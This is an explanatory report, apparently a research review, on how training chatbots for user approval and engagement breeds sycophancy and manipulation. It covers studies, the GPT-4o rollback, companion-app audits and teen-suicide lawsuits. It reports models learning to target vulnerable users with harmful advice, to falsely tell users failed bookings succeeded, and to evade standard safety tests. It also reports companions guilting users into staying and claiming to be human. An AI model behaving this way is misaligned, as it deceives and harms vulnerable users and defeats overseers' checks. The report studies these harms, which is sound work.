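Picking the highest-scoring of four replies can only promote what the model already produces. Suppose the model produces a manipulative reply 1% of the time, and that this reply always scores highest. Users would then see one about 4% of the time. Training the model itself on high-scoring replies removes that limit, because each round makes such replies more common and the next round builds on the result. Irvine and colleagues named this kind of training as their next step.

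*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects of repeatedly training a model with user approval, such as a thumbs-up, as the reward, rather than continued conversation. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training and almost always behaved well at the start.

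In the researchers' "therapy-talk" setting, simulated users described a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft and said they were tempted to give in. The chatbot replied, and another language model, playing the user, rated the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the chatbot to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely, then repeated the process with new conversations.

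At first, every simulated user approved of being encouraged to do the harmful thing. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them, and its encouragement became more extreme as training went on. In another setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, and the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

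Not everyone would approve of being told to keep gambling, so Williams and colleagues made only some therapy-talk users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot could read a profile that hinted at the user's type, for instance by describing them as overdependent on the chatbot or as able to make their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

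One simulated user, Pedro, had gone three days without methamphetamine and was exhausted at work. When his profile said he depended too much on the chatbot's guidance, a model trained with users of whom 10% were gameable told him to take "a small hit" to get through the week. When the researchers changed his profile to say he was willing to examine what his addiction was doing to his family, the same model challenged his belief that he needed the drug.

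### Why 2% of users can be enough

Training of this kind tries to maximise the average reward over all users:

average reward = (share vulnerable × their average score) + (share not vulnerable × their average score)

In an invented example, 2% of users are vulnerable. An honest reply scores 0.4 with them and 0.7 with everyone else, while a harmful reply scores 0.9 with them and 0.2 with everyone else.

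| What the chatbot does | Vulnerable users (2%) | Everyone else (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.694 |
| Always harmful | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.214 |
| Harmful only with vulnerable users | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.704 |

A chatbot that can't tell users apart scores best by being honest with everyone, but one that can recognise vulnerable users scores slightly better by treating them differently. The pressure on the model to do so is substantial, because it learns from individual conversations, and in every conversation with a vulnerable user the harmful reply scores more than twice as high as the honest one. A company watching the average score would see it rise only from 0.694 to 0.704, and might reasonably conclude that the update was a small improvement.

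How sure must the model be? In this example, a harmful reply gains 0.5 if the user is vulnerable and loses 0.5 if they aren't. If *p* is the probability that the user is vulnerable, the expected change in score is:

0.5*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*)

This is positive only when *p* is above 0.5. If 2% of users are vulnerable, there are 49 other users for each vulnerable one, so a clue must be more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among others to raise *p* above 0.5. A saved profile or a long chat history could provide such a clue, but a single sad message probably couldn't.

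Williams and colleagues tested different clues using a population in which half the users were gameable. The chatbot could learn from clues unrelated to vulnerability. When gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to target the people who liked red, and learned faster than it had from profiles describing people as gullible. When both kinds of user opened with identical messages, the chatbot had to tell them apart from the rest of the conversation. It then behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users but also with 20% of the others. Such mistakes do little to reduce the gain from targeting when half the users are gameable, but would probably cancel it if only 2% were.

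A mention of homework could serve as a cue, as the colour red did, if teenagers tended to approve of replies that adults would reject. The model could learn this cue without anyone telling it that these users were children. Williams and colleagues didn't test this possibility.

### Tests and safeguards that missed the problem

The researchers ran their trained chatbots through standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Even the most harmful ones often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of therapy-talk users had been gameable, their scores were no different from the original's. This makes sense because the test questions lack the clues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

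Reading real conversations would work better. In a random sample of 100, about two would involve vulnerable users, and the chance of finding none would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. But whoever reads them has to recognise the harm. Encouragement to steal is easier to spot than a failure to mention the drawbacks of online bingo, and the language models that Williams and colleagues used as judges often missed such omissions.

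Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce harm in therapy-talk, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. It did improve scores on the standard tests, which could make a harmful chatbot look safe. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot trained this way stopped lying about failed bookings but tried to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

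Google's Gemma 2 models developed similar behaviour. The largest has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with Llama's 8 billion, but all of these models are small by current standards. A larger model might be better at spotting vulnerable users, or its safety training might be harder to undo, and these experiments can't show which.

The simulated users are a bigger limitation. The researchers instructed a language model to approve of harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. They argue that this doesn't matter much, since a small minority is enough. That is a fair answer to the objection that most people want good advice, but it doesn't settle whether real users give consistent enough feedback for a model to learn the pattern, or whether a real company's other training would outweigh it. The experiments show only that if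 some users reward harmful replies and the model can recognise them, this kind of training can teach it to target them.

### Do real people reward bad advice?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the first half of that condition. The researchers first tested 11 leading models for sycophancy. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and sided with the poster in 51% of Reddit posts where the community had voted that the poster was in the wrong.

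The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults, whose average age was 38. In the most realistic one, 800 people chatted with an AI for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

People who used the sycophantic model were more certain that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Training a model on either ratings or return visits from these users would therefore reward it for agreeing with them more.

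"Dependence" in the title means trust and an intention to return after one conversation, which is much weaker than emotional dependence. The study also had no neutral model for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement, so the results can't show whether flattery attracted people or criticism put them off. This hardly matters for training, because the gap between the two ratings is enough to favour the flattering reply.

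In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmer chatbots were also more sycophantic, which makes the effects of the two traits hard to separate. In another of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied them independently, giving 804 people a sycophantic or critical reply to an imagined dilemma, in either a warm or a machine-like style. Sycophantic replies made people surer of themselves and more inclined to return to the chatbot, while warmth had no significant effect on either. A cooler tone may therefore do little to reduce the effects of sycophancy, although reading a single reply is very different from a month of conversation.

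None of this shows that people would approve of the extreme advice in therapy-talk. Being told you were right to snap at your sister is pleasant and, unlike that advice, usually not dangerous. The experiments also didn't include minors, so they can't show whether teenagers reward flattery more than adults do.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update also made the chatbot validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. The company changed the chatbot's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

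OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and user approval. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Giving user ratings more weight in training can reward flattery, even if nobody intends it and each training signal is reasonable on its own. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal counts for 90% of the total and user ratings for the rest, the honest reply scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If the primary signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

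The update also included changes to memory and newer data, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. User ratings are a likely cause of the sycophancy, but the company hasn't published an experiment that isolates their effect. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The difference matters because Kirk and colleagues found that first impressions of warm chatbots can overstate their lasting appeal.

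OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the users who tried it in A/B tests liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Return visits apparently influenced the choice as well. According to The Decoder, which summarises a New York Times investigation, a version called HH internally became the favourite because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, a blog post that quotes the investigation, adds that four employees described the effect on daily returns. If they are right, ratings shaped the model during training, and engagement then helped to decide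 which version the public got. Choosing from a handful of candidates optimises for engagement much more weakly than training on it directly, but it can favour the same behaviour.

The problem began before the April update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders were already getting strange emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), describes another user signal besides thumbs. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe, but the approach produced what one person who worked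 on the model called a "wow" bump in daily users.

User signals kept their commercial appeal after the embarrassment. Schechner and colleagues report that in December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", apparently believing that the company had dealt with the worst side effects. According to Fortune (2026), when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, attached users protested as they had the previous August, again partly because the newer model seemed cold. A company that listens only to its keenest users may be under pressure to bring back the flattery.

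The April update differed from therapy-talk in that it flattered users in general, so they noticed and OpenAI withdrew it within days. A model that flattered only 2% of users might have gone unnoticed, especially if those users enjoyed it. OpenAI hasn't reported finding any such targeting. It did say that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

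### Manipulative replies can have other causes

A chatbot can produce a manipulative reply without training on engagement or ratings. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that language models also learn from human text in which people manipulate each other. For example, a model trained on many novels about jealous lovers can write convincingly as a jealous lover. This applies to every large language model, and perhaps more to Chai's, given the extra training on fiction.

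A persona prompt, the written description of a companion's character, can have the same effect. If it calls the character "possessive", the character may sulk when the user mentions a friend. Companies can also build pressure into the app itself, using what *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) calls "relationship-based deceptive patterns".

The causes call for different remedies. A company can rewrite a persona prompt in an afternoon, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's instructions on that Sunday night. Behaviour that comes from training is harder to remove, and OpenAI had to go back to an earlier model. Engagement and ratings also need separate attention, because they don't always favour the same replies. A user might give four stars to a reply that helps them end a difficult day and go to sleep, but a reward model that predicts further messages would give it a low score.

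Researchers can't tell from a single manipulative message which of these causes produced it. They would have to compare the same model before and after training on engagement, with the persona prompt unchanged. Williams and colleagues could make a similar comparison for training on user approval because they controlled the training, but outsiders who test a commercial app usually can't.

Chai is the clearest known case of a companion company optimising for engagement. Its 2023 paper describes selecting replies to real users this way, but does not report whether Chai later retrained the chatbot as planned or still uses the method. OpenAI has confirmed that it trains on user ratings and looks at usage patterns when it tests new versions, but neither practice is the same as training ChatGPT to prolong conversations. Character.AI relies heavily on persona prompts, many of them written by users.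 Neither Chai's paper nor OpenAI's statements show how Character.AI or Replika trains its models. Either company could pursue engagement through notifications, new features or better characters without using it as a training reward.

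## Which manipulative tactics do companion apps use, and do they work?

When a user says goodbye, companion chatbots often reply with something that makes it harder to leave, such as a reproach or the promise of a secret. In experiments with adults, these replies delayed people's departure by about 25 to 80 seconds on average, and many people used the time to say goodbye again. Testers posing as children have received similar messages, but the experiments included no minors, so they can't show how children respond.

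### 1,200 goodbyes

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied goodbyes because they signal that a user is about to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg". At least one appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions, and in more than half of the longest conversations. A tactic that depends on a goodbye could therefore be used in only a minority of conversations, but in many of the longest ones.

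The researchers then sent 200 goodbyes to each of six apps. The paper calls these "real farewells", but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversation. After four exchanges of small talk, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the reply. Two researchers read every reply and agreed almost perfectly on which were manipulative.

The five companion apps used at least one manipulative tactic in 37.4% of their replies. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, used none. The table shows the six tactics. Their shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

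| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
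| Restraint | Acts as if the user can't leave without permission | "No, you're not going" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user hadn't said it | (continues the conversation) | 3% |

The most common tactic, a reply such as "You're leaving already?", is also the mildest, and a friend at a party might say the same thing as a compliment. Even if those replies aren't counted as manipulative, at least 24.6% of all the companion apps' replies contain another tactic. Some definitions are broader still. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of chatbots' behaviour, counts "Come back anytime" as an engagement hook, although the phrase can be ordinary politeness.

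The apps are also hard to compare with each other. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so each app's percentage partly depends on which characters were popular at the time. Sampling a jealous boyfriend instead of a patient history tutor, for example, would raise an app's percentage. Character popularity can't explain Replika's 31%, because each Replika user has a single companion.

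### Do the replies keep people talking?

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion similar to the one in their loneliness experiments. The software then told participants to choose one of three goodbyes to send. Jessie answered with a randomly assigned reply, either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The researchers paid them for any extra time but didn't tell them in advance that they would.

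The table shows what people did next. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which other participants rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that replied this way.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Messages sent | Would stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
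| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat significantly longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure, a 14-fold increase in engagement, is for the number of messages after the "one more thing" reply. It is so large mainly because hardly anyone answers a neutral goodbye. The "one more thing" reply added about three messages and 82 seconds. It also left out the thing it promised, so people had to write back to hear it.

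Participants said goodbye because the software prompted them to, so the study is a weak test of whether a reply can keep someone chatting when they want to leave. A manipulative reply that works on someone who has set aside time for a paid study might not work on someone with a bus to catch.

Another experiment, with 1,160 adults, compared the "one more thing" reply with a neutral one after either five or 15 minutes of chat. The tactic worked equally well after both. It evidently doesn't require a long relationship with the chatbot, although 15 minutes is too short to show whether such a relationship would change its effect.

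### Curiosity, anger and politeness

To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked how curious, angry, guilty and interested in continuing for fun they had felt on reading Jessie's reply. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular feeling:

effect through curiosity = (rise in curiosity caused by the reply) × (extra engagement per point of curiosity)

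Curiosity helped explain the extra time, messages and words that followed the "one more thing" reply. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for all five tactics, but not the extra time. This fits with people sending a quick complaint and then leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

In the five- and 15-minute experiment, people expected to enjoy continuing about as much after the hook as after a neutral goodbye (about 57 out of 100), but the hook raised their curiosity by 15 to 18 points. They wanted to carry on without expecting to enjoy it more, which is a small example of the gap between wanting and liking that Kirk and colleagues looked for over four weeks.

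Curiosity can't be the whole explanation, though. In that experiment, it accounted for only 6 or 7 extra seconds in the model, whereas the same hook had added 82 seconds in the first experiment. Participants also rated their feelings after chatting, so someone who had stayed for five minutes may have inferred from this that they had been curious.

Politeness may explain much of the rest. The researchers read 250 conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which the participant had sent at least one more message. In 75.4% of them, the person said again that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely, 31% continued out of curiosity and 15% objected, and some people did more than one of these. One participant reassured the pleading chatbot, "You have been more than enough". Another asked the chatbot that had described grabbing their arm, "Are you threatening me?"

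The 75.4% is a share of the people who kept writing, not of everyone who received a manipulative reply, but it means that much of the extra "engagement" was users saying goodbye a second time. The questionnaire didn't ask about politeness, so the researchers couldn't estimate how much of the effect was due to it. A company that only counts messages wouldn't distinguish users who have become interested again from those trying to leave without being rude.

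### What the tactics cost the company

In the last experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange with an imaginary companion app and rated how they would react. They considered all five tactics more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but wanted to punish only some of them. Restraint and emotional neglect made people much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, and more likely to think the company deserved to be sued (37 and 31 out of 100, against 17 for the neutral goodbye).

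The "one more thing" reply did not significantly worsen the results on any of these measures, even though it had kept people longest. A company that tested all five replies and tracked both engagement and complaints would therefore probably keep this one and drop the arm-grabbing reply.

These are reactions to a single message from a fictional app. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might forgive a clingy message, or might find it much harder to resist. Recognising a tactic may not help much. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people who recognised manipulative design still reported that it influenced them.

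### When the chatbot seems to need help

De Freitas has since proposed an explanation of why a chatbot's apparent distress might keep people from leaving. Attachment theory describes one system that makes people seek comfort and another that makes them give it when someone else is upset. A companion that says "Please don't leave, I need you!" may activate both, so that leaving means losing a source of comfort and also abandoning someone who seems to be suffering. De Freitas calls this "caregiving-system capture".

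On De Freitas's account, chatbots may replace human company by using up the care people would otherwise give to others. A man who spends each evening reassuring his companion chatbot, for example, may have little patience left for his brother's problems. This differs from the usual explanation, which is that a chatbot satisfies people's need for company or lets them avoid the unpredictability of others.

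De Freitas makes two predictions, neither of which the paper tests:

- Making users more attached to a companion, for instance through personalisation or repeated conversations, should make its displays of distress more effective at keeping them.
- Feeling responsible for the companion, or guilty about leaving it, should help explain why heavy users see less of other people, even after researchers account for how much comfort they get from it.

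The existing experiments offer little support for this account. Of the five replies, emotional neglect is the clearest appeal for care, but it kept people for the shortest time, and guilt explained none of its effect. However, participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and the account is about people who have come to care about a chatbot. A trial like Kirk and colleagues' could test the first prediction by having the chatbot express distress when a randomly chosen half of the participants say their final goodbye. If the account is right, the distress should have a larger effect on people who spent the month with a warm version.

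For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had long romantic relationships with an AI companion when they were 18 to 25. Most also shared parts of their chats. Companions claimed to need the users' care, begged for their love and picked arguments. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited participants on social media, partly by contacting people who had already posted about their experiences, so the study can't show how common such behaviour is.

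De Freitas suggests that adolescents may be especially vulnerable to these appeals, as may older people who have lost the relatives or pets they used to look after. That is plausible, but participants in the goodbye experiments averaged 42 to 46 years old, and the researchers didn't select them for loneliness. A lonely 14-year-old might find it far harder than they did to leave a character that begs, or might have met so many clingy characters that begging has little effect. The size of the effect in these adults is therefore not a reliable estimate for minors or lonely people, and could be too high or too low.

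### Testers posing as minors

Several groups have had adults pose as minors to see what chatbots send them. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI describes tests guided by Stanford University's mental health and technology lab, Brainstorm, in which some accounts imitated users aged 14 and 17. Companions often said that they weren't human, but on every test account they also claimed several times to be real, to have feelings or to do human things. One told a "14-year-old" that it dreamed about them. Another questioned whether a "17-year-old" really cared about it, which resembles the guilt appeals in the farewell audit.

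Every chat carried a notice that the character was AI, but the testers report that they stopped noticing it. Some also found that the restrictions on sexual content for teenagers seemed to stop applying when they switched from text to voice. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) reports that other companions, including Nomi and Replika, similarly claimed to be real.

These tests show what a teenager could encounter but not how often, because the testers were looking for problems and published examples rather than rates.

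For *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adult testers from the American campaign group ParentsTogether Action, working with another group, Heat Initiative, spent 50 hours talking to Character.AI characters while posing as five invented children aged 12 to 15. They recorded 669 harmful replies, about one every four and a half minutes. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation (296), followed by emotional manipulation and addiction (173), which included characters claiming to be human, demanding more time together and complaining of feeling abandoned.

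The report doesn't give the total number of replies the characters sent, so readers can't convert the 173 into a percentage to compare with the audit's 26.5%. The testers also held their longer conversations only with the 26 of 50 characters that had been most forthcoming in a first chat, and they sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves.

In one conversation, a tester posing as "Amir", aged 14, told a superhero character that he didn't need the kids at school because he had her, and asked how they could spend more time together. She first suggested using his free time better and negotiating with his parents. When Amir proposed sneaking his phone into school, she called it a great idea and explained how to hide it. A real child might well have said the same things, but the character mostly followed the tester's lead, so the transcript is better evidence that it wouldn't restrain a child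 than that it would draw one in.

The messages that arrived after testers stopped chatting are harder to attribute to leading questions. Many characters sent notifications or emails that urged the "child" to return, and one told Amir she was growing impatient. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined the interfaces of five popular companion apps and also found substantial manipulative design and game-like features outside the conversation.

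General-purpose assistants can also encourage longer conversations, though in milder ways. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (November 2025) of mental health support criticised chatbots for ending replies with follow-up questions instead of directing teenagers to people who could help, and found that their safeguards weakened in long conversations. Common Sense Media says it tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teenage accounts where available. Meta told Education Week (2025) that the tests predated important safety updates. Follow-up questions aren't manipulative in themselves, since good doctors ask them too, but they become a problem when a distressed child needs to stop chatting and go to a parent for help.

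### What Meta's rules allowed

In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had written rules permitting its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children (carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*). The document, more than 200 pages long, set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. It did forbid describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

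Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were errors and contradicted company policy, which prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent.

The passages are unlikely to be a simple slip, because the document said that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. Several departments would have had to miss them in the 200 pages. However, the document also said that its rules didn't necessarily describe ideal replies, so the passages permitted such replies without necessarily asking for them. Meta's written rules tolerated romantic talk with minors, but none of the reported passages was about keeping children online for longer, so they don't establish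 whether Meta allowed it to increase engagement.

Meta later restricted teenagers to characters focused on education and creativity, in what a spokeswoman called "interim changes", according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025). A second Reuters article, published alongside the first, concerned a man with a cognitive impairment who died while trying to meet a chatbot character he believed was real, according to Hendrix's *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (2025). Robert Mahari of Stanford argues in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) that this case shows children aren't the only vulnerable users, and that anyone who is lonely might be vulnerable too.

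### Can a chatbot manipulate without anyone intending it?

In everyday speech, manipulation suggests a purpose. A friend who cries when you get up to leave is manipulating you if she fakes the tears to make you stay, but not if they are real. De Freitas and colleagues partly build purpose into their definition, describing the tactics as an attempt to override the user's intention to leave. But the researchers who classified the replies saw only the text, so they couldn't tell whether anyone was attempting this.

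The clingy language found in the audit puts the same pressure on users whether or not the company intended it, which is the best answer to a sceptic who says it isn't manipulation. The US Federal Trade Commission, which the paper quotes, describes manipulative design as "obscuring, subverting, or impairing consumer autonomy", which defines it by its effect on people. By that definition, a guilt appeal can be manipulative even if the model was only predicting what a lonely character would say next. Intent still matters for deciding how much to blame the company, but a company that discovers such replies and leaves them in place has chosen to keep them, even if it never planned them.

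De Freitas and colleagues don't claim to know why the chatbots give these replies. The replies might be deliberately designed, result from training that rewards continued conversation, or imitate role-play.

The strongest evidence that manipulation is designed comes from the messages apps send outside the chat to users who have left. A language model produces text when software prompts it, so someone at the company had to decide that the app would contact these users, even if nobody wrote the exact words. For replies within the chat, De Freitas and colleagues point to Flourish, whose lack of manipulative replies they attribute to its focus on well-being. Flourish shows that a companion app can respond politely when a user says goodbye, but it is only one app, and it differs from the others in its characters and business model as well as its aims.

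The training explanation doesn't easily account for Chai's result. Chai is the company known to have selected replies because they kept people talking, yet it had the lowest rate of the five companion apps. It may have changed its methods since describing them in 2023. Or its reward model may have favoured replies that make a conversation more interesting throughout, which wouldn't necessarily affect how the app responds to a goodbye.

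Role-play probably accounts for some of the replies, particularly those describing physical restraint. The chatbot that grabbed the user's arm described the action between asterisks, as people do when they write stories together online. General-purpose models also behave badly when researchers ask them to play companions. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models character descriptions and had another model play a user who pressed them towards 13 categories of harmful behaviour, including manipulation and control, self-harm, and hate speech. On average, 9.8% of conversations became unsafe when the model replied once and 28.1% when it replied seven times.

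A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, so those figures don't mean that the models got worse as they went on. If each reply carried an independent 9.8% risk, about 51% of seven-reply conversations would be unsafe. The rate after seven replies differed widely between models, from 5.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to 57.9% for Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Both played the same kinds of character, so playing a companion doesn't make such behaviour inevitable.

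Other tests suggest that models tend to encourage companionship even when they aren't given a character to play. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) sent 368 prompts to four models, all since superseded, and found that replies reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. Such replies aren't necessarily manipulative, but a model that tends to give them may need little prompting to object when the user leaves. In *CompanionBench* (2026), which tries to distinguish real support from a show of warmth, models specialised for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom.

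Outsiders could test the role-play explanation more directly by giving a popular character's description to several general-purpose models, saying goodbye 200 times to each, and comparing the replies with those on the original app. If the general-purpose models produced pleas to stay just as often, the description would be enough to explain the pleas. If they mostly produced ordinary goodbyes, the app's own model or hidden instructions would be the more likely cause.

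## What do the deaths and lawsuits involving minors establish?

Several families have sued chatbot companies after a child's suicide. The conversations in their court filings are evidence that chatbot characters engaged in romantic or sexual role-play with children and did not direct suicidal children to sources of help. They don't show that chatbots make suicide more common among teenagers. The best-known cases settled before a judge or jury decided what caused the deaths.

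Most of what the public knows about these cases is allegation, meaning one side's account. An admission by the defendants, or a finding by a judge or jury after hearing evidence, would carry more weight, but the settled cases produced no admission or finding about what caused any death.

### The cases against Character.AI

Megan Garcia filed the first case in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide that February. She sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the Harvard researcher). She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired both founders.

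A court order attached to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), her statement to the US Senate, summarises her allegations. Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023 and was addicted within a couple of months. He mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, some of which engaged in sexual role-play with him. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without one of these characters, which had asked him to stay faithful to it. He became withdrawn, left his basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media.

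Other families then sued. The table summarises their allegations, using the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which describes several of the cases, and Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). The last row comes from a press release by Gibbs Mura (2026), the law firm that filed that suit.

| Suit | Filed | What it alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | December 2024 | A chatbot encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that killing parents was a reasonable response to screen-time limits |
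| Colorado, first suit | September 2025 | Characters had sexual conversations with Juliana Peralta, 13, who told one of them about her suicidal plans and died in November 2023 |
| Colorado, second suit | September 2025 | The app exposed a child to highly sexual conversations |
| New York | September 2025 | The app exposed a child to highly sexual conversations |
| Northern California | August 2026 | The app's human-like design can foster dependence and contribute to depression, self-harm and suicidal thoughts |

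In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle with families from several states, including Garcia's. Nolan reports that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the filings contained no admission of liability.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death in 2025. They claim ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". According to Nolan, OpenAI has denied that its products were responsible and says it is working with mental health professionals to strengthen ChatGPT's protections.

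Many similar suits have followed. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes a father's claim that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to suicide. His suit is one of 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI, not all of which involve minors.

A claim that ChatGPT encouraged a suicidal teenager doesn't show that the teenager was attached to it. These cases may be better evidence of how an assistant handles a crisis than of one-sided attachment, which is central to Garcia's case.

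### Kentucky's theory of harm

On 8 January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies and its founders under consumer-protection and privacy law, so the case does not depend on any one child's death.

The complaint alleges that the app's design harms children. In its account, characters imitate people so well that children trust them and form emotional bonds with them, and some characters insist they are real despite an on-screen notice that they are AI. Children then share private feelings with characters that may respond with sexual content or encouragement to self-harm, because the filters work poorly. The company earns money from subscriptions and uses the conversations to improve its model.

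The complaint says that until late 2025 the app accepted whatever birth date a user entered. In March 2025 the company introduced reports for parents that showed how long a child spent with each character but not what they discussed. A child could avoid the reports by changing the email address on the account. Kentucky alleges that children can still use a false birth date to reach the open-ended chats now closed to minors.

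Kentucky also accuses Character.AI of deception. The company promised on its website that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". The state argues in its complaint that the founders knew the risks, partly because Google had refused to release chatbots they had built there.

Some of the evidence in the complaint is weaker than the state suggests. The state claims that more than a third of teenagers choose AI companions over humans for serious conversations. In Robb and Mann's survey, a third of companion users, or about a quarter of all teenagers, had ever done this. The state also redacted many passages based on the company's confidential documents, so outsiders can't check what may be its best evidence.

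### The companies' defences and the court's ruling

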